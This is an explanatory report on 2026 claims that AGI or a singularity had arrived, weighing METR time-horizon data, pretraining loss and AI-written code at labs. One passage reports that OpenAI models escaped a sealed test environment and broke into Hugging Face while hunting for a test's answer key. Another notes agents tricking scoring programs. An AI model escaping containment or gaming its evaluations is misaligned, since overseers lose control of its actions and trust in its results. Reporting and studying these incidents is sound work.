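# Claims that artificial general intelligence or a singularity is imminent, and the scepticism of working software developers

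## What AGI and the singularity mean, and who said in 2026 that they had arrived

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across almost all intellectual tasks. A technological singularity is a point at which AI-driven progress becomes so fast that people can no longer predict or control it. During 2026, the leaders of several AI and chip companies said that one or the other was close or had already arrived. Many of the software developers who use AI models every day see them as useful tools whose work somebody still has to check. Much of the disagreement is over definitions. Speakers use very different standards for AGI, and some of the year's most widely repeated statements included no definition.

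Most of the people who made those statements help to run frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The developers who doubt them build or maintain software for a living and use the models without training them. The two groups overlap, since frontier labs also employ software engineers, who work with the same kinds of tools that the labs sell. Opinions also differ within each group. Shivam reports in *AI singularity explained* that in July 2026 more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing frontier AI development in case they are ever needed. And a developer who rereads every line that a model writes may still expect AGI within five years, because the developer's distrust is about the tool as it is now.

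### Language models and coding agents

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Engineers start with a neural network, which is in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers. They have it guess the next word in many passages of existing writing and adjust the numbers slightly whenever the guess is off. The trained network writes by predicting a word (strictly, a fragment of a word), adding it to the text and predicting again. Further training rewards answers that people or automatic checks rate highly, which makes the model follow instructions. To guess well, a model has to learn grammar and also, as Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a considerable amount about the world. But training does not guarantee that a likely continuation is true.

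A coding agent is a language model that can operate a computer. Suppose a developer asks one to fix a bug that crashes a shop's checkout page. An ordinary program around the model, called a harness, passes it the request and a list of permitted actions: open a file, search the project, change some lines, run the tests. The model outputs the name of an action, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then predicts what should come next, so if a test fails, its next edit can take account of the error message. The loop continues, sometimes for hours, until the model outputs that the task is done. Because that output is also a prediction, it can be wrong. The agent may have tested the wrong thing or fixed the symptom and left the fault, so the developer has to check the work.

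### Where different people set the bar for AGI

The term AGI caught on with a small group of researchers in the 1990s, when AI was out of fashion. Ben Goertzel, one of them, told Musser that people who talked about building real thinking machines were seen as nutcases. The definition matters more now because of the money involved, but it is still unsettled.

The best-known definition of AGI, in OpenAI's charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is demanding because the systems must work largely on their own and do better than people, but lenient because they need to do better only at most of the work, and unpaid work is excluded. The charter doesn't limit the definition to desk jobs, so on a plain reading it also covers nursing and plumbing. In *Our vision for the future of AGI*, OpenAI used a much looser phrase, "AI systems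 that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work or autonomy.

A second common definition, which NDTV used in reporting Google DeepMind's forecasts, is AI that matches or surpasses human abilities "across virtually all cognitive tasks". Unlike OpenAI's definition, this one excludes physical work and only requires AI to match humans, but it covers virtually all tasks rather than most. A system that outperformed people in most jobs but kept failing at a puzzle a child can solve could meet OpenAI's definition but not this one.

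Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford set a far lower standard for AGI. They argued in a 2023 essay that it already existed, because the language models of the time could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. They distinguish how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas adds that language is a special case because a machine that has mastered it can go on to an open-ended range of other skills. Musser objects that human minds are not built this way, since people who lose their speech to brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas answers that linguistic and reasoning abilities are not cleanly separated in language models. Joscha Bach, another of the AGI pioneers, is unconvinced for a different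 reason. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would learn better from far less reading, whereas current models have to be trained on the internet.

The 2023 definition is coherent and returns "general" to something close to its original meaning. It also makes the question of whether AGI has arrived much less urgent, since almost nobody who asks it wants to know whether a chatbot can do a wide range of tasks poorly.

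The last definition comes from a March 2026 podcast, in which the interviewer Lex Fridman proposed to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, that AGI might mean an AI able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Fridman called this perhaps a "ridiculous definition". Huang took it to mean that the company would not have to last.

### The singularity, and why it is a different thing

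The idea of a singularity is older than the term AGI. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could design a better machine, which would design a better one still, in a process that would soon run too fast for people to follow. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?*). In 1993 the computer scientist Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman machines within thirty years. He called their arrival a singularity, taking up a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann about a point beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge was interested in the consequence of the explosion, which was that the old ways of forecasting would stop working once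 something other than people shaped events.

Ray Kurzweil brought the word "singularity" to a general audience with his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. He expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merging of people with computers around 2045. The merger is still central to his idea of the singularity. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he described machine language as "a way of us expanding who we are", and he expects the expansion to be exponential.

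Good's loop is now called recursive self-improvement. AI builds better AI, which builds better AI again, with people contributing less each time. The loop is the clearest way to tell the singularity from AGI. AGI is a level of ability, while the singularity is a claim about speed and control. Either might come without the other. A system as capable as a good human researcher might improve itself no faster or more cheaply than human researchers could. A system that excelled at AI research and little else could start the loop while failing at many ordinary tasks.

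Outsiders could in principle check for recursive self-improvement too, though the evidence would be inside the labs. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, makes this point in TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026). He accepts self-improvement as the right test but would not confidently say that anyone has passed it. The same article distinguishes writing most of a product's code from designing a successor model, a larger task that also involves the architecture, the training data, evaluation and aligning the new system with what people want. Claims about AI-written code tend to blur this distinction.

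Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described a softer version of the singularity in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity". He argued that the transformation would unfold gradually, with each new ability becoming routine. He wrote of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which he distinguished from an AI that rewrites its own code with no human involved. According to Fortune (2025), he meant that researchers were using AI to help them build more capable AI. Altman reported hearing from scientists who were two or three times as productive as before, and wondered what would follow if a decade's research took a year, or a month. His version is so gradual that, unlike with the unmistakable break Kurzweil describes, an observer could never say that it had not yet begun.

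### The statements of 2026

Huang spoke first, on 23 March. Fridman asked whether an AI that could build a billion-dollar company was five, ten, fifteen or twenty years away. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. The explanation that followed was much more modest. "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever," Huang said, and described an agent creating an app that a few billion people use for 50 cents before it goes out of business. Asked whether an AI could run such a company, Huang said only that it was possible. Huang put the odds of 100,000 agents building something like Nvidia at "zero percent", and predicted that Nvidia would employ more software engineers in future, because their purpose is to solve problems and coding is only one of their tasks. Most working developers could agree with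 nearly all of this, though not with calling it AGI.

Demis Hassabis, then running Google DeepMind, said at Google's developer conference on 20 May that AGI was "now on the horizon". He also said, "I think we will realise we are standing at the foothills of singularity". Afterwards he gave a date for AGI, 2029 or 2030, so his is the only one of the five statements that plainly places AGI in the future. In August, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), Hassabis was handing over daily control of the lab to become chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and concentrate on the future of AGI.

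The two statements that followed in July came after an accident. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This happened during an internal test of hacking skills, with the models' safety restrictions reduced. The models were looking for the test's answer key. On 22 July Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trains frontier models, wrote on X, "We are in the Singularity". He was replying to a post about recent AI advances that included the break-in, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026). Musk did not define the term in his post. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* records a similar declaration by him in January.

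Altman followed on 25 July, saying on the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity. This is the moment." He recalled that colleagues at OpenAI had talked about it over lunch a decade earlier "in a very not-serious way", and said it would now be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took this to mean that AI could now improve itself, but that was the broadcaster's interpretation. Altman's only definition on record was the gentle one from the year before.

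Asked for his view, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, one of the best-known researchers in the field, said, "No, and nor does Altman". Russell pointed out that a month earlier Altman had said AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If the loop Good described needs AI to do the research, then by Altman's own estimate even a significant fraction of that work was nearly two years away. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, who has long warned of uncontrollable AI and has no motive to play it down, said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity."

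Altman could answer Russell by pointing to the essay, since a gradual singularity may begin well before machines do most of the research. But that answer is open to Yampolskiy's objection. Without the self-sustaining loop, the claim is only that progress is very fast and AI is helping with it, which few of the sceptical researchers deny.

The break-in divided people along similar lines. James Barrat, who writes books on AI risk, agreed with Altman that the moment had come and cited the incident as proof that AI had "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group thought it proved less, because he would expect a singularity to involve AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. These models were pursuing a task that people had given them until OpenAI shut them down. Jackson's account fits the facts better, but it is still somewhat worrying that,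 according to TechCentral's reconstruction, OpenAI took days to work out that the intruder was its own.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the last of the five statements on 3 September, at the release of the company's model GPT-6 Astra. He told reporters that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" that had come in bits and pieces, though he had once expected a single big moment. He said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people could reasonably call Astra the first AGI model if they wished. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman did not say yes. In the exchange, quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The briefing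 ended with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and left it to users to decide about Astra.

Huang and Brockman said that AGI had arrived, Musk and Altman said that the singularity had, and Hassabis said that AGI was a few years off. All five were giving their own opinions, and OpenAI's position as a company is more cautious than Altman's or Brockman's remarks. In a statement of its plans, OpenAI forecasts that AI doing AI research will become the determining factor in the pace of progress "within the next few years". On 30 November it published an essay on keeping people in control, credited jointly to Altman, Brockman and the company. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the essay proposes limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well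 beyond human ability, may outstrip people, and concludes that OpenAI would rather never build it than lose control of the future. Brockman's remark is consistent with the essay because AGI is a lower bar than superintelligence. Altman's July remark is harder to reconcile with it, unless "singularity" means something much gentler than it meant to Good or Vinge.

### Would Astra count as AGI?

It meets Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard, as did far weaker models three years earlier. It would probably pass Huang's test too, if he was right in March about what existing agents could do, but the business with the 50-cent app was hypothetical.

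It is harder to show that Astra can do "virtually all cognitive tasks". At the release, OpenAI reported that Astra could lay out a circuit board, build a 3D city scene, draft a tax return and help to improve a mathematical result about the gaps between prime numbers. It also did far better than earlier models on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations. These successes are remarkably varied, but no list of successes can establish "virtually all", because the definition depends on how many tasks the model still cannot do. Goertzel, who has every reason to welcome the arrival of AGI, told Musser after using Astra that it did nothing he could not do himself. He valued its greater speed but found that it lacked a creative spark.

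The definition in OpenAI's charter requires the most evidence. Astra would have to outperform people at most economically valuable work, and the demonstrations at its release covered only work done on a computer. Axios cautioned that even there, it remained to be seen how well the model would handle such advanced tasks in the real world without critical errors. On what OpenAI showed that day, Astra had not met the charter's definition, partly because that definition also covers physical labour. The charter also requires a system to be "highly autonomous", and one that works faster than any programmer can still fall short of that if a programmer has to review everything it produces.

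## The case for imminence from the speed of recent progress

People who expect AGI within a few years usually care less about whether Astra counts as AGI than about how fast AI got this far. They extrapolate from three claims. The first is that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete has grown for about seven years, at a steady or rising rate. The second is that the causes of that growth, mainly more computing power and better training methods, are still operating. The third is that a few more doublings in task length would bring the best systems to jobs that take a skilled person weeks or months. Much of the argument's appeal is that it needs no theory of what intelligence is, but it depends on all three claims being true.

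Some forecasters became much more alarmed in the autumn of 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the widely read scenario *AI 2027*: "Unfortunately, it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Ajeya Cotra, who works at the research nonprofit METR, said that some of the evidence, taken naively, pointed to extreme superintelligence within a year. Both timelines are shorter than those of most people who work on AI safety, who put such dangers a few years away.

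Much of the evidence comes from METR. It is a group of about 30 people in Berkeley, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. Its funding comes mainly from private philanthropy, though AI companies give it free computing credits. Its best-known work is a chart of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

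### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, comes with clear instructions and has an outcome that a program can score. One task from the original set is to write code that matches payments in different currencies and time zones without counting any twice. The AI critic Gary Marcus points out in *The latest AI scaling graph* that the instructions run to 3,000 words and that experts needed nearly 24 hours on average.

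The next step is to time people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them broadly the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful completion times, an average that one very slow worker can't distort much. The agent then tries each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work.

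Each model ends up with a scatter of success rates, generally high on short tasks and low on long ones. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to success against the logarithm of task length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the probability is one half. Each doubling of t divides the odds of success by e^β.

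Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.5. Its odds of success are even on a 16-hour task, and each halving of the task's length multiplies them by about 1.65. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, which takes 2.8 halvings, so the 80% horizon is 16 hours divided by 6.8, or a little over two hours. With a steeper slope of 1, it would be about six hours. The slope of 0.5 is an assumption, but it is reasonable for recent models. The blog post *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, which uses an index of general capability that Anthropic publishes, predicts a 50% horizon of 20 hours for that model and an 80% horizon of 2.8 hours, a ratio of about seven.

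The 16 hours in a 16-hour horizon is the time a person would need for the task, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model can be much more reliable on some than on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was then about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. A developer who knew in advance which tasks were which could get a lot out of such a model, but in practice developers have to find this out as they check its work.

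### From minutes to a working month

In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the task set from 170 to 228. The long-run doubling time stayed at seven months, but the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161, and since 2024 it was 89 days. On this scale GPT-4, from 2023, has a horizon of under four minutes. GPT-5, from August 2025, reaches about three and a half hours, and Claude Opus 4.5, from later that year, reaches more than five.

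The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* points out that doubling every three and a half months amounts to a tenfold increase each year. Even people who track this progress professionally have underestimated it, as a METR researcher admits in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The researcher calculates that the older trend would have put the best model's time horizon at somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. By May of that year, METR had measured an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more.

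A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16. A working year of 2,000 hours is seven doublings away. The wait depends on which stretch of the trend continues:

| Doubling time | From 16 hours to a month's work | From 16 hours to a year's work |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (since 2024) | 10 months | 20 months |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 15 months | 30 months |
| 7 months (since 2019) | 24 months | 49 months |

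Counting from May 2026, the middle row puts a month's work in August 2027 and a year's work in late 2028. Even the slowest row reaches a year's work by the middle of 2030, close to the date Hassabis gave for AGI. The argument persuades people who distrust grand claims about superintelligence because it reaches a startling conclusion by assuming only that recent trends continue.

METR's newest measurements, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), add much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that certain abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse at work that calls for judgment.

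### Pretraining loss

Besides the time horizons of finished models, a second kind of evidence comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A later stage, reinforcement learning, rewards good answers. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or fragment) that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

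In November 2026 OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the loss of the company's models on a sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and the latest models are below 0.8. The typical probability given to the right token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% at a loss of 0.76. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and the post's author, argues that new abilities tend to appear as the loss falls, and that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more to appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7.

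Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the new rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take between five and six months, compared with more than three years at the old rate.

LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the acceleration has a fairly mundane cause. On this account, OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, progress should slow once the backlog is gone. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, crediting the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing and less to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design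 of the newest models. Catching up can still leave a company with a much better model, but it gives no reason to expect progress to continue at the same pace.

There are also doubts about the measure. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. Zvi reports both worries in the newsletter *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but doubts the first. Microsoft has since scored one of its own models on OpenAI's test, using the same tokens, and got 0.819, well below GPT-4's figure. At least one other company has therefore made large gains on the same scale, though one model's score can't show how fast those gains came. On 4 December Anthropic released its own loss curve, which also falls over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. There,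 Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

That omission greatly affects the extrapolation. Zvi observes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period, the 50% time horizon rose from about four minutes to about six hours, so anyone tracking only loss would have concluded that progress had stalled.

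### The mathematical results

The mathematical results of late 2026 are harder to dismiss. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns where a particular function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It was originally 17.4 million lines long, but Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

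Time horizons don't cover work like this, because nobody can say how many hours a skilled person would need to find a proof that generations of skilled people failed to find. The results therefore don't extend METR's trend line, but they do show that these models can do more than recombine what people have already worked out.

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and the breakthroughs came suddenly when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. On this basis, Pachocki thinks research on pretraining could see a similar run of breakthroughs as early as 2027. The analogy is weak, as he partly concedes, because deep learning depends more on experiments. A new training method needs computing time before anyone knows whether it works, whereas a proof is finished once a checker accepts it. Zvi also questions how far lower loss caused the leap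 in mathematics, since everything about the models was improving at once.

### How firm the measurements are

All of METR's numbers depend on how long tasks take people, and METR has measured fewer of those times than its chart suggests. It timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the sample of people tiny and biased towards METR's peers. The people also started each task without prior context. METR says its times probably overstate what a professional would need in a familiar project, and compares its workers to new hires or freelancers.

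Defenders of the extrapolation have a good answer to most of this. If every human time is double what it should be, so is every horizon, and the line moves down by one doubling with the same slope. At 131 days per doubling, that delays the forecast by about four months. The answer fails only if the error grows with the length of the task, which could be happening because the long tasks are the ones with estimated times.

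A shortage of long tasks also makes time horizons hard to estimate. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were as long as 16 hours, and METR warned that measurements above that level were unreliable. Its interval for Mythos ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, it estimated 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that David Rein of METR has publicly stressed how noisy such estimates are. Predicting horizons from other benchmarks, an attempt to avoid the problem, has produced conflicting results. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates 87 hours for Mythos, while *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* estimates about 34.

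In calendar terms these gaps are smaller than they look. The whole Mythos interval spans 2.7 doublings, or about a year of progress at the recent rate. Noise does more to weaken claims of acceleration, since one or two noisy points at the end of a line can make it appear to steepen. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. More tasks would help, but they are expensive to build and to time. A discussion on LessWrong, *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, suggests that METR may be able to tell whether next year's AIs make researchers ten times as productive and still be unable to tell whether the AIs' time horizon exceeds 200 hours. If so, METR's chart will never show the horizon passing one working month.

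A more basic objection is that benchmark scores can rank models without showing how much better one is than another. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes this objection to measures of AI progress in general. Hours of human work are easier to understand than test scores or loss, but going from 16 hours to 32 doesn't necessarily take the same improvement as going from 8 to 16.

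### Whether 50% is too low a bar

When the Mythos estimate caused alarm, Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model had exhausted METR's tasks only at the 50% success level, and that plenty of room for improvement remained at 80% or 95%. A 50% success rate is poor for most paid work. He also credited much of the recent gain to conventional software around the models, such as code interpreters and checking tools. That matters for understanding how language models work, but less for forecasting what agents will be able to do, because better tools also make agents more capable.

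If the slope of the curve stays at 0.5, requiring higher reliability delays the conclusion but doesn't refute it. The 80% horizon would always be 2.8 doublings behind the 50% horizon, so it would reach any given length about a year later. The 99% horizon would be 9.2 doublings behind, or a little over three years, which puts it at under two minutes today. METR reasons similarly. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take a large number of very short tasks, but it expects the trend at 99% to resemble those at lower reliability levels.

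The reply depends on the slope holding steady, and lately it may not have. In the comments on *METR Time Horizons*, readers noticed that the 50% horizon had started growing faster than the 80% horizon, though the two used to rise together. Part of this difference may come from METR's statistical model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tried other reasonable versions of the model and found that most of them lower the recent 50% estimates, which are the most quoted, and often raise the 80% ones, which would narrow the gap.

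### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which make them easy to measure but unlike most jobs. Witkin quotes METR's own list of the differences: the tasks involve no other agents, few of them limit resources, and very few carry a penalty for a mistake. People in an office may also disagree about what needs doing and, afterwards, about whether it was done well. According to METR's index of its research *Notes*, project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests on one popular coding benchmark.

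METR accepts that its agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. It also reports that time horizons in the other fields it examined differed in length but also grew exponentially. If agents' progress on messy work merely lags behind their progress on clean work, the gap would again only delay AGI.

There was little data to test this on until OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which reports on research tasks inside the company. Between March and October, the estimated share that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to those four percentages gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The October figure is far below the 16 hours that METR found for Mythos months earlier. But the horizon doubled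 about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, and at that rate it would reach a working month around the middle of 2029. Four percentages are too few to support a forecast, but they suggest that the growth on METR's chart is real and that the horizons it shows are much too long.

The same fit is far less encouraging at 80% success. The curve flattened between March and October, so the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to about 16. Those lengths are well below any that the percentages cover, so the exact values mean little, but Naam comes to a similar conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data from OpenAI and Google, he finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict, and that the gap is widening. The reply about delay cannot explain a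 widening gap. This is the best evidence so far against the short forecasts, though it covers only a few months at a couple of companies.

Weak judgment may be the main reason for the gap. In METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is much harder to apply to questions such as which line of research to pursue. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis dates from the same month as the rejected evaluations. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in Epoch AI's trial of everyday work met the standard expected of an employee.

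### Whether the trend will last

Exponential growth in the real world eventually slows. METR has seen no slowdown, so it fits an exponential, but it also notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential. The chart therefore can't show when growth will slow.

The recent speed-up has an identifiable cause, which may be temporary. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* dates the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, when companies began to use much more reinforcement learning and let models work through a problem at length before answering. Progress sped up around then on three of its four measures. The fourth gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training hasn't focused on. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that reinforcement learning grew from a small part of training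 until it rivalled pretraining, and that a company can make that change only once. If the boost ended there, progress would return to the older trend of doubling every seven months, having moved less than a year ahead of it.

However, the trend has already continued after one of its causes weakened. Pretraining barely improved at OpenAI for almost three years, but horizons kept doubling because of reinforcement learning. Now pretraining is improving again. Companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars have good reason to look for a new source of growth when the last one weakens, and so far they have found one. This makes a sudden stop in the next year or two unlikely. It is weaker support for a forecast that needs seven more doublings in a row, especially one that also needs AI to do messy tasks reliably.

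AI's own contribution to building AI could make the line steeper still. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that most of the gain came from Anthropic's own AI.

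## The case for imminence from AI that writes code and does AI research

People who work at the labs also argue from what they see there every day. AI already writes most of their code and is taking over research tasks. Faster research yields better AI, which can take over more of the research. If this loop is speeding up, AGI will arrive even sooner than METR's trend line implies. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was "absolutely wild" how few people recognised how close the end of the exponential was.

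The labs do not claim that AI already improves itself without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the fullest public statement of the argument, describes full recursive self-improvement as "not inevitable" but says it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. Altman aims to hand a significant fraction of research to AI by March 2028, and according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by then.

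### Engineers who have stopped writing code

In *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic employee reports, "It's now been ~5 months since I last wrote any code myself." A colleague says that people come up with the ideas and models implement and test them about ten times as fast as before. Another employee left Claude to work for a day or two with little help, and would have been "mildly impressed" to get the same results from a junior colleague in that time. One person is less cheerful, admitting to having "no idea what I've been up to anymore" on days when everything breaks.

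These employees are anonymous, and Anthropic chose the quotations and sells the tool they describe, but its records support them. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, the company reported that Claude made more than 90% of "contributions" in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, or give the share of Claude's code that reaches customers without human edits. No outsider has verified the internal records behind the number.

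Other companies also report high shares of AI-written code, including 75% at Google and 20% to 30% in some of Microsoft's projects. In *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI*, Thubron warns that these numbers are hard to compare because some companies count new code, others count shipped code, and others count any AI-assisted work.

The volume of code may be more informative than the share written by AI, because a person can still make nearly all the decisions when a model writes nearly all the code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In the third quarter, according to the prospectus, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much. The jump from 8 to 45 may come partly from the change from a typical engineer to an average one, since a few people running large teams of agents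 would pull up the average. Anthropic concedes that even the factor of eight almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, has considered what an eightfold rise in code implies. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time on code, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if writing code took no time, they could finish at most twice as many projects and so write at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means they have changed how they work. They may be writing code instead of planning, or writing programs they would once not have bothered with. A commenter on Kwa's post gave a less impressive example from their own team, which now tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

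A common formula in economics assumes that one kind of work can partly replace another. With equal weights, output is proportional to √(code × other work), so eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. That is still a very large gain for highly paid engineers. Anthropic gives an example of work that would otherwise have waited. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years.

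### How much of the research Claude does

Writing code is only part of building a model. People also have to decide which experiments to run and work out what the results mean. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, tries to measure Claude's role in the whole process. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

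To get this figure, Anthropic's own models examined internal records, such as Slack messages, and rated the work on a six-level scale from Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels. At the lowest, AI has no part in the work. At the fourth, AL3, it does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. "Leads" is a somewhat generous word, because a person still sets the task. At AL5, AI would find a problem, solve it and deploy the solution by itself, and Anthropic found no area of its research where Claude does that.

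Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for this kind of measurement and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A model that consistently overrated its own work would inflate both the February and the August figures, so that bias can't easily explain such a steep rise. A change in how staff write up their work might explain some of it.

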